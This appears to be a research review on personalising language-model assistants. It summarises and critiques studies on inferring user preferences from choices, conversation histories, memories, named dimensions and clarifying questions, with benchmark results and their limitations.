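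The model can adapt to a new user from a few of her choices, without further training, and the system can put newer choices in the prompt when her preferences change. But eight binary choices can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user. If she chose a short, informal answer all eight times, it would be unclear whether she cared about length or tone. A model trained on many users' choices can infer which is more likely. If most people who choose such answers care about length, it will favour short ones, which is right for most of these users but wrong for those who care about tone.

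No public dataset was large enough for this, so Singh and colleagues generated over a million preferences with language models. The main test used 1,500 invented people, each based on an age, a region and a gender. To get varied answers, the researchers had a model list different viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each one.

The invented people also had to be consistent. If a description didn't mention diet, the model judging on that person's behalf might pick a vegan cake for one question and a steakhouse for another. When this happened, the researchers had GPT-4o choose an answer at random and add a line to the description justifying the same choice next time. This reduced the unpredictability of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69. The change makes learning easier, but real people are far less consistent than these invented users.

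GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of the original model, Llama 3.2 3B, on behalf of invented people the model hadn't seen in training. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's answers.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no extra training | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 67.3% |
| Pooled preference training with IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
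| FSPO that first writes a description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9% |

In the fifth row, the model turns the choices into a short description of the user and uses it to answer. This worked nearly as well as giving the model the true description. As in *Personalized RewardBench*, a short written description of the user helped more than the raw evidence did. The system can also save the description for later questions.

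### FSPO with real people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, in equal numbers by gender and continent. Each participant chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and the model used those choices as examples. For 11 more questions, participants compared a personalised answer with another model's, and the instructions didn't identify which was which. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the same varied data without preference training 72.3% of the time.

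This is better evidence than a simulated user's opinion, because the people whose choices the system learned from also judged the results. The researchers kept the answers similar in length, format and number of viewpoints, so participants weren't just rewarding longer or neater text. But this meant the study couldn't test preferences about length and format. The questions asked for everyday recommendations. The researchers call the study preliminary.

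The main weakness of the test with real people is that it did not compare FSPO with a model trained on pooled preferences. In the simulated test, the pooled model beat the original model 72.4% of the time without any information about the individual user, so some of FSPO's success with real people may come from preference training in general. Including the pooled model would have helped separate that effect from the effect of personalization. A more direct test would give FSPO another participant's nine choices and check whether people still preferred the answers based on their own.

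FSPO also correctly predicted 82.8% of held-out choices in PRISM, while pooled IPO predicted 61.7%. FSPO's score is surprisingly high, because none of the personalised methods Rezk and colleagues tried on PRISM beat their pooled model's 64.5%. The result appears in a brief appendix to the FSPO paper, with few details of the test. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to the same opening message, which gives up to six overlapping comparisons. If some of those were in the prompt and others in the test, the model could have predicted choices without learning the user's lasting preferences. The result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

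### When more examples would help

FSPO's win rate with simulated users rose from 65.7% with one choice in the prompt to 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. Using only a tenth of each simulated user's training preferences lowered the win rate to 70.1%. In that test the model had too little data, as did the separate reward models that Dong and colleagues trained for each person.

More data won't help if every example has the same ambiguity. The user with ten short, informal answers needs to see different pairs of answers, and the fine-tuned Mistral model probably needed training examples in which users revealed their preferences by choosing. In either case, a different penalty could change the model's guess but couldn't recover the missing information.

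Other failures come from the training objective, and more data can make them worse. Suppose a manager writes brusque emails, knows that they upset people, and wants an assistant to help her sound kinder. Fine-tuning on her old emails trains the model to sound like her, so it might pick up some of her brusqueness from 50 emails and would reproduce it faithfully after 5,000. To learn what she wants, the model would need different training targets, such as drafts she corrected or answers she chose because they were kinder than her own.

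## Inferring unstated preferences from conversation histories

Most users leave an assistant a long record of requests for help with emails, translations and recipes that reveal their preferences only incidentally. Few leave corrected drafts or comparisons between pairs of answers. In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how well models infer preferences from a record of such requests, then trained a small model to do it better.

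### How PersonaMem-v2 works

The benchmark has 1,000 simulated users. GPT-5 turned a short description of each one into a persona with a job, relationships, beliefs and a medical history, and gave the personas more than 20,000 preferences in total. It then wrote a conversation of two to six turns for each preference. In these conversations, the user usually wants help with something else, as in the email about a vegetarian dinner. Each user's conversations together form a history of up to 32,000 tokens. A longer version reaches 128,000 tokens by adding conversations about maths problems and faulty code, which reveal no preferences.

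Some of the conversations could mislead a model. A user may paste in a message that someone else wrote, or test the assistant with a made-up example. Another user likes vegetarian recipes at first, then asks for high-protein meals after starting a fitness routine. Users also ask the assistant to forget things, or accidentally reveal a phone number that it shouldn't use.

At the end of the history, the user asks a new question and the model picks one of four answers. All four are reasonable but only one suits this user, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In an open-ended version, the model writes its own answer and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether the answer reflects the user's preference. GPT-5 filtered the questions, rejecting any that a model could answer without the history or that had more than one suitable option, which left about 30% of them. According to *Inferring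 Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), the 5,000 test questions come from 200 of the users, about 25 each.

### What the scores mean

Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models from 2025. Their abstract gives an accuracy of 37–48%, but the main text says 40–55%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two ranges probably cover different results. The higher one is for the GPT-5 models only and includes written answers, while the lower one looks like the multiple-choice scores of all six models. This reading fits the paper's other claims, including that a multiple-choice score of 53.8% is better than GPT-5's. That claim would be wrong if a GPT-5 model had scored 55% on the same questions.

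GPT-5-Chat chose correctly 45.6% of the time. A model that identified the right answer to 27% of the questions and guessed on the rest would do about as well.

It is hard to know what a good score on PersonaMem-v2 would be, because only GPT-5 checked that the right answers followed from the histories. Some questions may have no answer that a careful reader could find. Guo and colleagues had people attempt 200 implicit-preference items from their own benchmark, and their high accuracy showed that the conversations contained enough evidence. PersonaMem-v2 needs the same human check, especially since GPT-5 wrote both the hints and the right answers, and a closely related model was tested and also used to judge the written answers.

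These six models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) includes its implicit preferences as the harder part of a set of three tests. The most comparable result for recent models is from *HorizonBench*, where the best model got only about half the questions right, but that test used different simulated users and five options instead of four.

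Other benchmarks test different kinds of unstated preference. *APM* (2026) tests whether a model can infer style preferences, such as tone and length, from conversation history alone. *CUE-Mem* (2026) adds images and audio to the histories. In *UserToolBench* (2026), an assistant has to choose and use software tools for someone whose profile it can't see. The paper points out that marking each choice as right or wrong ignores how much a mistake would matter to the user.

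### Stereotypes and other people's preferences

Jiang and colleagues broke the scores down by kind of preference, averaging over all the models and both history lengths.

| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype | 48.9% ± 5.7 |
| Neutral | 41.6% ± 3.3 |
| Goes against a stereotype | 33.0% ± 5.0 |
| Stays the same | 40.1% ± 2.7 |
| Changes | 35.4% ± 10.5 |
| Belongs to the user | 42.1% ± 4.9 |
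| Belongs to someone else | 17.5% ± 11.7 |

To label a preference as stereotypical or not, the researchers showed it to GPT-5 without the persona and had the model predict what sort of person would hold it. The preference fitted a stereotype if the prediction resembled the real persona, and went against one if the prediction described an opposite sort of person, as it might for a retired accountant who loves heavy metal. The stereotypes are therefore GPT-5's own associations.

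Jiang and colleagues conclude that models rely on what is common in the population rather than on the individual's behaviour. The 16-point gap is good evidence that models use population patterns, but not that they ignore the individual's behaviour. Even an ideal reasoner would infer stereotypical preferences more accurately, because a preference that is rare among similar people takes more evidence to establish, as with the vegetarian emails.

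A system that reasons this way will be right more often than one that makes no assumptions about the population, as long as its assumptions are accurate. But its mistakes will fall mostly on users with unusual tastes. The assumptions are also less accurate in PersonaMem-v2 than they might be in real life, because the dataset was deliberately built to give each persona preferences of all three kinds. Researchers could directly test how much models depend on stereotypes by deleting the one conversation that reveals a preference and measuring how often the models still choose the stereotypical answer.

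The measured effect may also depend on how a model learns about the user. In an example from *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was asked to predict how much confidence a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia would have in elections. Its answer when given his profile contradicted its answer when given a dialogue that hinted at the same facts. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and finds that conclusions about personalization and bias vary with the cue used. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) adds that most earlier studies used artificial histories, as PersonaMem-v2 does.

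The lowest average score, 17.5%, is for distinguishing other people's preferences from the user's own. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a friend's message about loving very spicy food, and a week later asks for dinner ideas. A model that has mistaken the friend's taste for the user's will pick a very spicy curry if it is one of the options. Such mistakes would explain why the average is below the 25% expected from guessing, though scores varied so much between models that some may have done no worse than chance. The gap between the scores for changing and stable preferences is weaker evidence, because it is smaller than the variation in the scores for changing preferences.

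### Is reasoning the bottleneck?

Jiang and colleagues argue that models fail because they reason poorly about the hints, not because the histories are too long. They note that GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, which do well on reasoning tasks, scored best, and that cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 made no significant difference.

The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shorter history leaves out only the conversations about maths and code, which are easy to tell apart from an email about dinner. The remaining 32,000 tokens contain about 20 other preferences, so the model has to find the right conversation as well as interpret it. To separate these two steps, researchers could first give the model only the conversation that reveals the preference, then give it the preference in a plain sentence. An improvement from the first change would show that the model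 had trouble finding the evidence, and a further improvement from the second would show trouble interpreting it.

*HorizonBench*, by Li and colleagues, ran a similar test on preferences that had changed. Two of the newest models scored no higher when given only the relevant conversations than when given the full history, but they did score higher when given a sentence stating the change. This supports Jiang and colleagues' view, at least for those two models.

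When a user has stated a preference, finding the evidence can be harder than using it. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on LongMemEval, a benchmark that mostly covers information users have stated. The model answered 16.7% of the preference questions correctly when it had the full history, and all of them when a search supplied the 15 most relevant passages. The percentages suggest there were only about 30 preference questions, but the difference is still far too large to be chance.

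### Reinforcement training on the whole history

For their first remedy, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 18,000 questions about users who don't appear in the test. After a short period of ordinary fine-tuning, they used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model reads a history of up to 32,000 tokens and a question, then makes eight attempts, each with some reasoning and an answer.
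2. Each attempt earns a reward. For a multiple-choice question, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. For a written answer, three copies of GPT-5-Chat decide whether it reflects the preference.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

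If two of the eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts get scores of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each whole attempt, including its reasoning, so the model can learn which hints matter without anyone pointing them out. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

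The trained model reached 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on written answers, compared with 45.6% and 46.2% for GPT-5-Chat. Four-fifths of its training questions were multiple-choice. Training on multiple choice alone lowered the written-answer score by 13.1 points. Training on written answers alone lowered the multiple-choice score by 18.2 points and even the written-answer score by 3.7. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the judges' rewards were too unstable to learn from without the multiple-choice questions.

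This is a good result for such a small model, but "outperforms GPT-5" overstates it. GPT-5-Chat wasn't among the leaders in the first test. If the top of the 40–55% range is a GPT-5 model's score for written answers, the trained model beat it by about one point. The trained model was also trained on thousands of questions from the same source as the test, and the OpenAI models weren't. Part of what it learned may be how GPT-5 writes hints and phrases suitable answers. Testing it on real conversations, or on a benchmark with a different author, would show how much of the skill carries over.

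### A memory that the model rewrites

The second remedy avoids rereading the history for each question. The same small model reads it in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and keeps a written memory of at most 2,048. After each chunk it rewrites the memory:

M_i = f(C_i, M_{i−1})

C_i is the new chunk, M_{i−1} the old memory and f the model. After eight updates, the model answers the user's question from the final memory alone. It has to write the memory without knowing the question. GRPO gives every update the reward that the final answer earns, so the model learns to write down what later turns out to be useful.

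This version scored 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on written answers. It beat the model that reads the whole history by 1.4 points on multiple choice, which could be chance even with 5,000 questions. Its 4.7-point lead on written answers is more convincing, though GPT-5-Chat both supplied some of the training rewards and judged the answers.

Jiang and colleagues say that the memory makes the model 16 times more efficient, because it answers from 2,000 tokens instead of 32,000. That figure excludes building the memory, for which the model reads the full history and rereads its own memory several times, about 46,000 tokens in all. If we count only tokens read, the method reads fewer in total from the second question onward.

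People can read the memory, just as they can read the notes that commercial assistants keep. One example describes a user who enjoys riverside walks and photography in shaded parks in spring, and who avoids grassy areas because of a mild pollen allergy. If the allergy cleared up, the user could delete that line.

The memory can also lose details. The model makes each update from only the new chunk and the old memory, so if it leaves something out, it can't recover it later unless the user mentions it again. Weak hints are especially likely to be lost. The model might not record an email about one vegetarian dinner, and when a second email arrives, it has no record of the first. If it instead writes "probably vegetarian" after the first email, the second may look like confirmation, because the memory doesn't show that the first dinner was with the same friend. Storing only the conclusion saves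 space, but the model can't revise it properly without the evidence.

PersonaMem-v2 hardly tests the limit on memory size, because a user with 20 preferences has about 100 tokens of memory for each, which is plenty. Years of conversation would force the model to leave out much more.

Bao and colleagues measured how much rewriting the history can lower a system's score. Their system splits the raw history into passages of 256 tokens, finds the 128 closest to the question and uses a second model to pick the best 15. On MemoryAgentBench, whose tasks mostly aren't about preferences, it scored 48.3%. When it instead searched facts that a language model had extracted from the history, it scored 28.7%. Adding summaries to the raw text lowered the score from 48.3% to 42.5%, mainly because the system got worse at handling conflicting information.

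Those rewriting methods were not trained to select what to keep, so a trained memory might lose less. Preferences may also survive rewriting better than other details. On the LongMemEval preference questions, four systems that process conversations into memories scored between 90% and 100%. A developer who also keeps the original conversations can check them when a memory looks doubtful, but must store more of the user's private information.

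### Inferring a reason for one choice

The inferences in the trained memory are written in words, so people can check them. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) also put inferences into words, but for individual comparisons between answers. They gave language models a question with two answers and had them describe, in a sentence, a user who would prefer each one.

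In one comparison, someone asks whether brownies would be okay for a school cake drive. The chosen answer just says yes, and the model describes a user who "values simplicity". The rejected answer also mentions that the brownies may need individual wrapping, which would suit a practical user who wants to know about logistics. Ordinary preference training treats the second answer as worse, but when a description of the practical user is attached, it becomes the better answer for that user.

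To check the descriptions, the researchers had GPT-4o read each one and pick the answer that this user would prefer. With descriptions from the largest Llama 3.1 model, it picked the intended answer 91% of the time. (GPT-4o was also one of the nine models that wrote descriptions, so in that case it was judging its own work.)

The 91% measures whether a description fits a choice, not whether it is the reason for it. The model had already seen both answers, so "prefers concise answers" was enough to identify the shorter one. The person who chose it may have been in a hurry or thought the advice about wrapping was silly. One comparison isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

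The descriptions are more useful as training data. Balepur and colleagues attached them to the chosen answers and trained a smaller Llama model with DPO to write answers that suited a given description. They compared it with a model trained with ordinary DPO, giving both the same user descriptions. A separate judge model, Prometheus, rated the new model's answers more personal in 43% of comparisons, less personal in 29%, and tied in the rest. On a combined measure of personalisation and quality, where 0 means no difference and 100 means winning every decided comparison, the average gain was 14.5 for descriptions from rejected answers and 6.4 for those from chosen answers. We would expect the larger gain for descriptions from rejected answers if ordinary training already serves common preferences fairly well.

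Ten computer science students then wrote their own descriptions for 12 questions and rated both models' answers. They found the new model's answers significantly more personal and about as good at answering the question. This is encouraging, but the students had told the model what they wanted, so the study tested whether it could follow stated preferences rather than infer unstated ones.

The new model also followed user descriptions when it should not have. It denied that global warming was increasing when the user was described as a liar who wants to mislead others. Its memory aid for the word "venality" mentioned "black snake charmers" when the user was described only as "a black male". A system that inferred such a description from someone's conversations could give an insulting answer based on a demographic guess.

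### Ninety named dimensions

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes each user with a fixed list of 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness and how someone handles conflict. A user's preference on each dimension is positive, negative or neutral. The list comes from psychological theories of personality and needs, research on AI alignment, and interest tags from social media. Unlike the vectors and base rewards in many personalised reward models, every dimension has a name, so a user could read their profile and correct it.

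Their dataset, AlignX, contains 1.3 million examples, mostly from Reddit. A language model rated different people's replies to the same post on all 90 dimensions. The researchers then picked two contrasting replies and labeled one as the choice of an imaginary user. To give that user a history, they collected 16 replies to other posts with similar ratings, 16 similar comparisons and a written description. Each imaginary user is therefore a composite of anonymous people and is probably more consistent than any of them.

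One of the two trained versions of the model reads the evidence about the user directly. The other first converts the evidence into directions on the 90 dimensions, then into a short text such as "High Neuroticism, Detailed communication style", and uses only that text to answer. The second method assumes that a user's preferences are the same for every request, which isn't true of the chemistry teacher who wants short answers only when she has guests.

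The table shows how often each version favoured the right reply, where guessing would give 50%.

| Evidence about the user | Used directly | Converted to dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 replies | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| 16 comparisons | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Written description | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| All three | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| True directions | not applicable | 91.4% |

Li, Guan and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is inferring preferences, because accuracy rises from 71.1% to 91.4% when the model is given the true directions. But those directions come from comparing the two replies that the model has to rank, so giving them to the model nearly gives it the answer. The written descriptions have the same flaw, since a language model wrote them after seeing both replies. A description written in advance by a real user would probably help much less. The scores of about 60% from behaviour are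 more realistic, and the 30-point gap between them and 91.4% overstates the gain possible from better inference.

The model with named dimensions responds to the evidence it gets. When the researchers reversed all of a user's comparisons, it reversed its ranking in 51% of AlignX cases, while ordinary models did so in 3–8%.

Whether the named dimensions help depends on the dataset. On P-SOUPS, which uses artificial users with opposed tastes, the version with named dimensions scored 81.7% and the direct version 63.3%. On PRISM, which records real people's choices, the version with dimensions scored only 55.9%, compared with 68.2% for the direct version and 66.9% for Mistral 7B with no training on AlignX. One likely reason for the reversal is that the artificial users differ in clear ways that resemble the listed dimensions, while real people's reasons are messier. Converting their choices into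 90 labels may discard information that the direct version can still use.

### DeepPref and chains of inference

A longer chain of reasoning might reveal preferences that no list contains. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepPref, a dataset of 3,000 pairs of a stated preference and a question, to train models to reason this way. In one example, a user who doesn't want to share her real-time location asks how to keep her family updated. An app that sends her location when she arrives would satisfy the literal request, but it would also create a log of her movements, which she would probably dislike even more.

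The method has three stages:

1. A language model plays five experts, including a psychologist, a pragmatist and a contrarian, who each guess at what lies behind the preference. It extends the promising guesses step by step into a branching tree. A model such as GPT-4.1 then writes a critique of each step and scores it from −1 to 1.
2. A reward model learns to write such critiques and scores itself.
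3. The model that answers users first trains on the best chains. A form of GRPO then adjusts it, using a score for every step rather than one for the whole answer. Two attempts that reach equally good answers can therefore still earn different rewards for their reasoning.

The prompt always includes the stated preference, so the model has to extend it rather than infer it from a history. The table gives results for 300 test questions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged the answers, so that no model both wrote the critiques and graded the test.

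| Method | Followed the stated preference | Showed deeper understanding | Risked misleading the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reason first | 59.7% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.3% | 75.0% | 34.7% |
| GRPO with one score per answer | 83.7% | 70.3% | 30.7% |
| Full method | 84.7% | 76.3% | 32.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for almost all of the improvement. The full method leads it by only about four questions out of 300 in each of the first two columns, which could easily be chance. On PrefEval, the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.5 points on deeper understanding, but it beat a simple instruction to reason first by less than one point. Human raters gave it 3.92 out of 5 over ten-turn conversations and gave the next-best method 3.86. Every single-turn score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each averages only about five ratings.

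"Deeper understanding" is also a generous label. An answer counted if it addressed an unstated preference, expanded creatively on a stated one, or helped the user decide, for instance by presenting easily compared options. Only 65% of the full method's answers addressed an unstated preference.

A more basic problem is that the score for each step rewards surprising inferences. The scoring instructions cap a "safe, logical, but fairly obvious inference" at 0.69 and reserve the top scores for brilliant deductions. The users are invented, so nobody can say whether a deduction is true. In one published example, a user asks for outdoor ideas in the countryside but wants to avoid activities that involve animals because of allergies in the family. The inferences go from a wish for control over the environment to a wish for tranquillity, then for quiet reflection and emotional closeness. One of the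 final answers recommends birdwatching "from designated viewing areas", and the evaluator gave it 0.83. Watching birds from a distance may be safe for people with allergies, but it still involves animals, which the user wanted to avoid.

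## Finding out by asking

An assistant that doesn't know what a user wants can ask. In the allergy example, asking "Would watching birds from a distance be all right?" would have settled the matter without guesses about tranquillity or emotional closeness. But every question interrupts the user, and many wouldn't change the assistant's answer.

### When a question is worth its cost

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule from decision theory:

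net value of a question = expected value of the best answer after the reply − expected value of the best answer now − cost of asking

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and if none has a positive net value, it answers at once.

Of the three equally common types of summary reader, type A values long summaries at 4 and type B values short ones at 4. All three types value medium summaries at 1, and every other pairing of reader and summary is worth 0. With no information about the user, the best choice is a short or long summary, each worth 1.33 on average.

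Suppose the assistant asks "Do you want a long summary?" and users answer truthfully. A third say yes and get a long summary, worth 4 to them. The others are equally likely to be type B or type C, so the best choice for them is a short summary, worth 2 on average. Asking therefore raises the expected value by 1.33, to 2.67. If the interruption takes away 0.5, the assistant should still ask.

"Do you want a medium summary?" is worth much less. The third of users who say yes get only 1, and the others still get 2 on average, because the assistant can't tell type A from type B. The expected value is 1.67, so the question adds 0.33, which is not enough to justify the trouble of asking it. Yet both questions reduce uncertainty about the user's type by the same amount, because each separates one type from the other two. An assistant that picks the question that most reduces its uncertainty would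 have no reason to prefer the useful one.

How long a model should keep asking also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues had models play guessing games in which each question carried the same penalty, but a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. In their example, the method asked more questions about the diagnosis. It usually matched or beat simpler rules, such as asking until the model is 90% confident, even after the researchers had tuned those rules for each task. But it did badly when the penalty was high, scoring −0.96 at the highest penalty they tried, compared with 0 for never asking.

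The burden a question places on the user is the hardest part to measure. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same burden, though a fifth question probably annoys people more than a first. Zhang and Choi, in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that some users value speed more and others value care. The rule also covers only the current task. If a user's preferred length stays the same over ten summaries, one answer helps with all ten, so even the question worth 0.33 for a single summary outweighs its burden of 0.5.

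Sometimes it takes less effort to answer first and let the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for choosing between asking and answering. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates how a user with each intention would reply to a question or correct an answer, and asks only if asking has the higher expected value after accounting for effort. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined.

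In another test, an assistant prepared meals for simulated people with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, about six points more than an assistant that always asked. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50–52%, about the same as the assistant that always asked, but it asked far fewer questions.

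### PrefDisco

Questions should be most useful at cold start, when the system has no earlier data about the user. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested 21 models in this situation. They paired problems from ten existing benchmarks, covering maths, science, logic and social reasoning, with 100 invented users to make 10,000 scenarios. In each scenario, the user cared about only some of 20–25 possible qualities of a response, such as jargon or analogies, and cared about some more than others.

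Every model answered under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem. In the second, the researchers told it to find out the user's preferences and gave it up to five turns to do so. The simulated user answered each question accurately but volunteered nothing. In the third, the model received the full list of preferences. A language model then graded how well each answer satisfied each preference, and the researchers averaged the grades, weighting each by the preference's importance. They rescaled the result so that 0 means no better than the answer written from the problem alone and 100 means as good as the answer written with the full list.

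In 61 of the 210 combinations of a model and a benchmark (29.0%), the score was below zero, meaning that trying to personalise the answers made them fit the users worse on average. Nine of the 61 were within 1.5 points of zero and could be noise, but the lowest was −50.4. No combination scored above 40.3, so even the best attempt gained less than half of what the full list would have provided.

Models asked only 1.48 questions on average. Li and colleagues blame many of the failures on this, because models that asked more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.445). But when they made models ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved the fit on social reasoning and worsened it on maths and science, so telling models to ask more would not be enough.

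Personalisation also made models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems when they saw only the problem, 61.8% when they were also given the list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two-thirds of the loss therefore occurred even when models were told the preferences. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, and rose by 5.4% on questions about common sense. Li and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that reinforcement learning on maths ties models to a few solution methods, which fail when a user needs a different explanation. The cause may instead be that a short, non-technical answer leaves the model less room to work through the problem.

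The results depend on whether the invented preferences are realistic. Language models chose which qualities mattered in each scenario, and in a check on 20 scenarios, their labels apparently matched the majority of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time. Guessing would have matched about half the time. Some of the tested models may therefore have lost points for not asking about things few people would care about. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

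### Why training on single answers might discourage questions

Clarifying questions are still "scarce in practice", according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026). One possible reason is that annotators usually judge an assistant's next message without seeing how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, "speculate" that this favours complete answers based on a guess over questions whose benefit would only appear later.

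Suppose 60% of the people who ask about football rules mean one sport and 40% mean another. An assistant can explain the first sport's rules or ask which sport the user means. If each annotator has one sport in mind, 60% see the answer they wanted and choose it over the question, so training on the pooled choices teaches the model to guess. If annotators could see the conversation one turn later, they would see that asking led to the right answer for everyone, while guessing did so for only 60%.

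There is some evidence that preference training makes models worse at knowing when to ask. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) gave models the first part of conversations between people and compared each model's next message with the one a person had written. They looked for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". The more they trained Mistral 7B with DPO, the less its clarifying questions coincided with the humans'. They also found that, in models trained on human judgements, all three kinds of message became less common after preference training, by 7% with one algorithm and 12% with DPO.

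The same team found questions in 13.77% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback and 18.35% of the rejected ones. But the preferences in that dataset are synthetic, so this doesn't show that people dislike questions. Preference training also can't fully explain why models ask for clarification less often than people do. In conversations about emotional support, Mistral asked for clarification in 0.47% of its messages before DPO, compared with 3.05% for people, and DPO didn't clearly lower Mistral's rate.

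There is evidence that preference training made some small models from 2023 worse at judging when to ask. Annotators' focus on a single message may have caused this, and may explain how current assistants behave, but both ideas are conjectures. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that newer models tended to ask for clarification less when they spent more effort on reasoning. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to consider whether they need more information.

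### Training models to ask

If the problem is that annotators look only at the immediate response, developers can judge a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. Zhang and colleagues did this with ambiguous factual questions. A simulated user replied to each clarifying question, the model answered, and the researchers preferred the clarifying questions that led most users to the answer those users expected. They then trained three small models on those preferences with DPO.

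The trained models scored 33–37 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the answers match what users expected. The scores were 28–31 when an ordinary reward model, trained on single messages, chose the preferred questions instead. This shows that judging outcomes helps a model learn which question to ask. Every model in this comparison always asked, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training stops models from asking.

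Deciding whether to ask was much harder. Models that could choose between asking and answering scored only 24–29. One of them correctly distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. Instructions don't solve this. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, compared with 28% for people, but their timing was still poor.

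More recently, researchers have tried to make the questions themselves more useful. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to ask generic, safe questions unless training explicitly rewards them for reducing uncertainty. *TO-GATE* (2025) describes a training method that penalises ineffective questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues start with a complete user profile, generate questions whose answers are in it, and remove those answers one at a time. They then train a model to ask questions that recover the missing parts.

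Much of this work relies on simulated users, whose behaviour affects what a model can learn. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), GPT-4o plays a user who reveals one detail at a time, in under 20 words, and objects to vague requests like "Can you provide more details?". A model can't succeed with this user by asking for everything at once. But real users may ignore a question, misunderstand it or give up. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call evaluation with real users an important next step.

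### Learning from choices between two displayed answers

An assistant can also ask by showing the user two answers and letting them pick one. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces a benchmark called TutorDuel to test how quickly a system can learn this way. Each student asks 24 questions in one session. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles: rigorous proofs, worked examples, guiding questions, analogies, a concise cheat-sheet or patient step-by-step coaching. The student then chooses between an answer in each style.

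Choosing which styles to show involves a trade-off, because a pair that reveals a lot about the student may include a poor answer. The benchmark measures the cost as regret, which for one question is

regret = 2 · U(best) − U(first shown) − U(second shown)

where U is how much the student values an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the six styles are worth 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 to a student. Showing the best two gives a regret of 0.1. No system can do better, because it has to show two different styles. A random pair has an average regret of 0.8, which is 0.7 more than necessary. Showing the best and fourth-best styles has a regret of 0.5, or 0.4 more than necessary, so it removes 43% of the random pair's excess regret.

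The researchers' own method, CODuel, represents each student with seven weights. Six measure how much the student likes each style in general, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow a language model's ratings of which styles suit the question. Only the weights differ between students, as in methods with shared base rewards.

CODuel starts with no data and learns from each completed session which combinations of weights are common. It uses this as a prior for the next student and updates it after every choice. It selects pairs based partly on how much the student's choice would help with the rest of the session, so it may show a slightly worse pair now to learn more. If the prior didn't predict earlier students' choices better than learning about each student separately would have, CODuel stops using it.

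Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on three groups of 350 sessions, with students and topics they had not used to develop it. The table shows the percentage of random pairs' excess regret that each method removed.

| Method | Eight new student profiles | Students with mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel without earlier students' data | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best existing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
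| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best linear rule for each student, in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

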